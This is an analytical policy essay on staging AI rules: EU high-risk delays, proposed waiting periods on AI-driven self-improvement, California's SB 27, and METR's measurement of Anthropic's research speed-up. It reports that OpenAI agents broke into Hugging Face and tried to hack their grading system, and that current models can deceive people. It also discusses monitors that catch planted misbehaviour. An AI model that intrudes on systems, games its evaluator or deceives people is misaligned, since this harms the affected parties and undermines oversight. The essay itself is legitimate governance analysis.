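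Splitting the decision into parts also helps. The EU delayed all the high-risk duties, including an employer's or lender's duty to tell people that a high-risk AI system is helping to decide their case. That duty depends much less on technical standards than accuracy or robustness tests do. Lawmakers could have started it in 2026 and postponed the rest, which would have met part of the critics' objection. But companies would then have had to deal with two start dates, and disputes about which systems are high-risk would have begun earlier.

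### Making someone responsible

Evidence is more likely to arrive if the policy names a party to produce it and sets a budget and a date. For the EU's high-risk rules, this work was split between standards bodies, the Commission and 27 governments, so each could be late without being the sole cause of the delay. A single coordinator required to report every quarter would at least have alerted lawmakers to the problem before the last nine months.

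This remedy costs money, and it can produce a rushed study if the only penalty is for lateness. The party also needs a reason to want the answer. The Treasury was clearly responsible for the five tests and did careful work, but nothing required it to repeat the assessment. Parliament could have given one of its committees the power to order a new assessment, or scheduled one every three years. The EU similarly reports at least every two years on the readiness of most member countries outside the euro, but Britain's opt-out exempted it.

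### Limiting extensions

Without a *limit on extensions*, even short delays can add up. Suppose officials review a decision every six months and extend the wait 80 per cent of the time. On average they will extend it four times, for a total delay of two years. The average delay falls to 4.8 months if the policy allows only one extension, and to 8.6 months if it allows two.

A strict time limit will sometimes force a decision a few weeks before a good study ends. A policy can allow extra time for promising results, as the German app scheme does. It could also require anyone asking for an extension to give a completion date, state what result would change the decision, and accept a less favourable default in the meantime.

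A legislature can extend its own deadline by passing a new law, so it can't limit itself as firmly as it limits a company, but it can make the extension harder to justify. For example, the EU could require a public report by June 2027, six months before the first high-risk rules start, listing which standards are finished and who is responsible for the rest. If lawmakers then wanted to move the date again, they would know which duties companies could already meet, and they could postpone only the others.

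## A worked example of a staged rule on using AI to build AI

California lawmakers are about to debate a rule on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI companies use their models to build better models. The rule will need a default and a judge from its first day. Lawmakers have to decide whether a company must wait before using a new model to develop its successor, and what evidence should lengthen or shorten the wait.

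### Why Anthropic's chief executive wants a wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

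Amodei argues that another year or two to study today's models before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. These models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn about those dangers from them. Skeptics of a slowdown have long asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to do either and researchers could learn little from them about those dangers.

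Amodei's November essay proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. He wants the line drawn somewhere between using AI to write code that filters training data and having an AI system build its successor without any human understanding how. Companies have done the first for years, and he does not object to it.

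Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment and may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. During the delay, it moved staff to security work, and they fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. This suggests companies can use extra time well, although the figure is Anthropic's own and doesn't show how serious the problems were.

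### How much time a wait buys

A wait slows research less than its length suggests, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose a company's newest model makes research 2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the older model it must use while it waits makes research 1.8 times as fast. Work that would have taken 12 months with the newest model then takes 12 × 2 / 1.8 = 13.3 months. If the older model only made research 1.2 times as fast, the same work would take 20 months. A wait of the same length therefore slows research more when each new model is a bigger improvement on the last.

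The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a more detailed model of this process. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used it to estimate how much later AI would fully automate AI research and then nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

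| Length of the wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These delays are all much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. The estimates are very uncertain, and their agreement is weak evidence because they come from the same group's modelling. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal. He estimates that Anthropic's postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

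### Other proposals and the objections

In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the US government:

- Pause all improvement of frontier models for a time.
- Require companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish.
- Let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research.
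- Limit the risk a company may impose, for example to a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The numbers are examples of how strict the options could be. The compute shares would leave 5 per cent for everything else, including research on more capable models. The risk limit is looser than it sounds, since a company at exactly 1 per cent a month would create an 11 per cent risk over a year. Lifland and colleagues consider a risk limit the best option if assessors can assess risk well, but warn that it depends on subjective judgments that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse.

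Some critics think companies will never voluntarily slow down enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that a 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland also wants a pause as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

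Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks AI can be built safely and has great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei believes the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods. This would reduce the ground lost to China but not eliminate it. A delay of a few months may fit within the American lead, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and he doubts the lead is nearly that long.

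### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would impose a waiting period and cap the share of compute that a company may use for frontier AI research, including training. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Becker expects it to apply to five companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

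The bill has most of the parts of a staged policy, but some are incomplete:

| Part | What SB 27 provides |
|---|---|
| Stage | The cap and the waiting period both start on 1 April 2027 |
| Threshold | The size of the cap and the length of the wait are blank |
| Evidence | Companies publish monthly reports on their compute, their models' capabilities and how much AI speeds up their staff |
| Judge | The California Office of Emergency Services reviews both limits every quarter |
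| Branches | From July 2027 the office can also limit progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety |
| Verification | Independent checks of the reports start on 1 October 2028 |

The bill's strongest feature is its default, which makes a company wait even if nobody has shown that its new model is dangerous. The company therefore gains nothing by withholding evidence at the start. It may still sell the model, test it and use it for safety work while it waits, which limits the burden on customers.

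The blanks are the most important part of the bill. A 14-day wait would change little, but a nine-month wait could greatly change how the companies work. Lawmakers also need to say what evidence would change the limits. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options before it acted. These requirements guard against arbitrary decisions, but a company could plan better if it knew in advance which result would lengthen its wait.

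The independent checks would start 18 months after the cap. Until then, the office would have no power to audit the companies, and each company could choose how to count its own compute. The five members of the AI Futures Project who analysed the bill expect AI to match the best human AI researchers during 2027, and one puts the median date in May. If they are right, nobody outside the companies would verify the reports during the period that matters most. They support the bill despite their criticisms, and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

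The wait also restarts whenever a company changes a model's weights, so a company can't clear an early version and then improve it without another wait. But a company that found a safety flaw on day 50 of a 60-day wait would have a reason to delay fixing it for ten days. The office could avoid this by letting an independent evaluator approve repairs without restarting the wait.

A companion bill, AB 1, could provide some of the missing verification. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that the bill would place state-assigned evaluators at large developers and let the emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release. The evaluators could check compliance with SB 27 well before October 2028 if lawmakers allowed them to inspect compute records.

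Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that both bills implement recommendations from a report Governor Newsom's administration published in November, and in places go further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a separate report for the Carnegie Endowment that month, treats California's existing law, SB 53, as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but says the state still needs stronger verification and a response to recursive self-improvement. Another set of California bills includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

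### The exemption for smaller models

SB 27's limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues consider this one of its two main weaknesses, because a company could do its research with a new model just below that threshold. Such a model might be better than the older, larger ones the company was allowed to use.

The gap widens as the wait gets longer. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. After 60 days, a new model trained with 10^25 operations would match an older one trained with 1.2 × 10^25. After nine months, it would match one trained with 2.3 × 10^25. At this rate, the exemption would weaken a short wait only slightly, but it could undo much of a long one. If methods improved faster, it would weaken even a short wait more seriously.

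Lifland and colleagues want lawmakers to remove or revise the exemption. A rule could instead cover any new model that outperforms the best one the company may already use, whatever its size. This would leave small, specialised models alone, but someone would have to test every model that might qualify.

Companies could also get around the wait by outsourcing. A start-up could use a large developer's new model for AI research as soon as it went on sale, and the results might reach the developer. Preventing this would mean restricting what customers do with the model, which is much harder to monitor than the work of five companies.

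### The leaked federal draft

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

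The draft would permit a model by default and put the burden of proof on the government. This would protect companies from officials who act on a hunch or a political grudge. But if a court took the test to mean that a catastrophe must be more likely than not, the bar would be too high unless needlessly blocking a model did as much harm as a catastrophe.

The word "imminent" is also a problem, because officials would have to wait until they had little time left to prepare. They would also need evidence that the company holds. A fixed waiting period avoids both problems, but it restricts harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

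By the end of November, Amodei was publicly asking for more than the draft offered. He wrote that governments should be able to block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was "unacceptable", subject to a clear administrative process. He also wanted states to be able to go further than federal law in most areas. The leaked draft would have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic had said it would rewrite that part.

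Congress could still prevent California from applying its own rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. Newsweek describes another draft that would override, for three years, state rules on developing AI models.

### What METR could establish

Any of these rules would need someone to judge how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR tried to do this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

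METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

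An outside judge can therefore find out roughly how fast a company is moving and compare its public statements with its private ones. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, for example, that Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two in the public version of its August risk report but called a higher figure "plausible" in the private version. METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low.

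METR was less certain about the cause of the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Anthropic could have narrowed this uncertainty with experiments, for example by randomly giving some research teams an older model and comparing their progress with that of other teams, but these would have taken time and slowed some of its research.

The public can't check much of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason in a dispute about pace, since publishing a better training method would speed everyone up. But according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions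 covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have to trust METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop progress from accelerating further.

METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, which at least lets readers see where the gaps are. Some questions would have remained open even with full publication, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about how to interpret some of the evidence or were unsure what it meant.

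METR's visit lasted 78 days, longer than the shortest wait Amodei recommended. Evaluators who started from scratch with each new model would often finish after the wait had ended. They would need to work inside the companies all the time, with access the companies could not withdraw.

### A draft gate

The table below sketches such a rule. Every number in it is illustrative.

| Part | Rule (all numbers illustrative) |
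|---|---|
| Who must wait | Any new model that outperforms the best one the company may already use for AI research |
| Starting wait | 60 days, which later changes can never take below 30 or above 270 |
| Pace | How fast the company's models improved over the past year, compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval |
| Oversight | The share of 1,000 planted acts of misbehaviour that the company's monitors catch |
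| Advance | Pace interval entirely below 1.5 and at least 95 per cent caught, two quarters in a row: the wait falls by 15 days |
| Hold | Any result not covered by another row: no change the first time, then 30 more days for each further unclear quarter in a row |
| Retreat | Pace interval entirely above 1.5, or less than 80 per cent caught: the wait rises by 60 days |
| Stop | Pace interval entirely above 3, or less than 50 per cent caught: the company may use no new model for AI research until a later quarter avoids both results |
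| Judge | Evaluators whom the state appoints and funds through a levy on developers, with access to all records |
| Missing evidence | If the company withholds it, the wait rises by 60 days; if the evaluators are late, the quarter counts as unclear |
| Backstop review | After 24 months, the wait returns to 60 days unless the legislature chooses another length |

If more than one row applies, the strictest one takes effect. If the wait changes, the new length also applies to models already waiting, so a company can't avoid a longer wait by finishing a model just before the review.

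The wait rises faster than it falls because a company can make up for a needless delay more easily than the public can recover from losing control of an AI system. Someone who thinks slower research would cause many deaths by delaying medicines could reasonably choose increases and decreases closer in size. The state office would set these numbers, and the evaluators would only report whether the company had met them. The office could depart from the table if it published its reasons first.

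The evaluators would also have to commit to the tests and the method of analysis before seeing the results, and correct the confidence intervals to account for analyzing the data eight times, once each quarter.

### A clear pass

Suppose that in two consecutive quarters a company's models improve 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period, with an interval of 1.0 to 1.4, and its monitors catch 970 of the 1,000 planted acts. The wait then falls from 60 days to 45.

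The wait itself might be causing the low pace, in which case progress would speed up again once the wait got shorter. The rule therefore cuts the wait by only 15 days at a time. If the next review found an interval entirely above 1.5, the wait would rise to 105 days.

### A clear fail

Now suppose the pace is 2.3, with an interval of 1.8 to 2.9, and the monitors still catch 97 per cent. The wait rises to 120 days, because good monitoring doesn't cancel out a fast pace. A model already on day 50 has to wait another 70 days.

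If the result stayed the same, the wait would reach 180 days after the second review, 240 after the third and 270 after the fourth. At that pace, the company would make as much progress in a year as it once made in 2.3 years. The retreat could therefore be too slow, and a legislature worried about a sudden leap should choose larger steps or a lower threshold for the stop.

### Conflicting measures

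METR's figures for Anthropic would be a much harder case. The interval for the company's own models ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so its lower end was at the threshold. The estimate with other developers' models was 1.4, which is below the threshold. Suppose also that Anthropic's monitors caught 90 per cent of the planted acts, which is too few to advance but enough to avoid a retreat.

Under the draft rule, only the company's own models count. The interval is not entirely above 1.5, so the result is a hold and the wait stays at 60 days. If the lower end had been 1.6, the wait would have doubled. If the evaluators could choose their method afterwards, they could pick one with an estimate of 1.1 or one with an estimate of 2.9, and whichever side disliked the result would accuse them of choosing it.

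A second unclear quarter would raise the wait to 90 days and a third to 120. This would gradually shift the burden of proof towards the company and give it a reason to run the experiments that would produce a clearer answer. The longer wait would be unfair if the evidence were unclear because the evaluators had done poor work, so the company should be able to ask a second team with the same access to repeat the analysis. With a second team, the public would also no longer have to rely on one group's reading of evidence it can't see.
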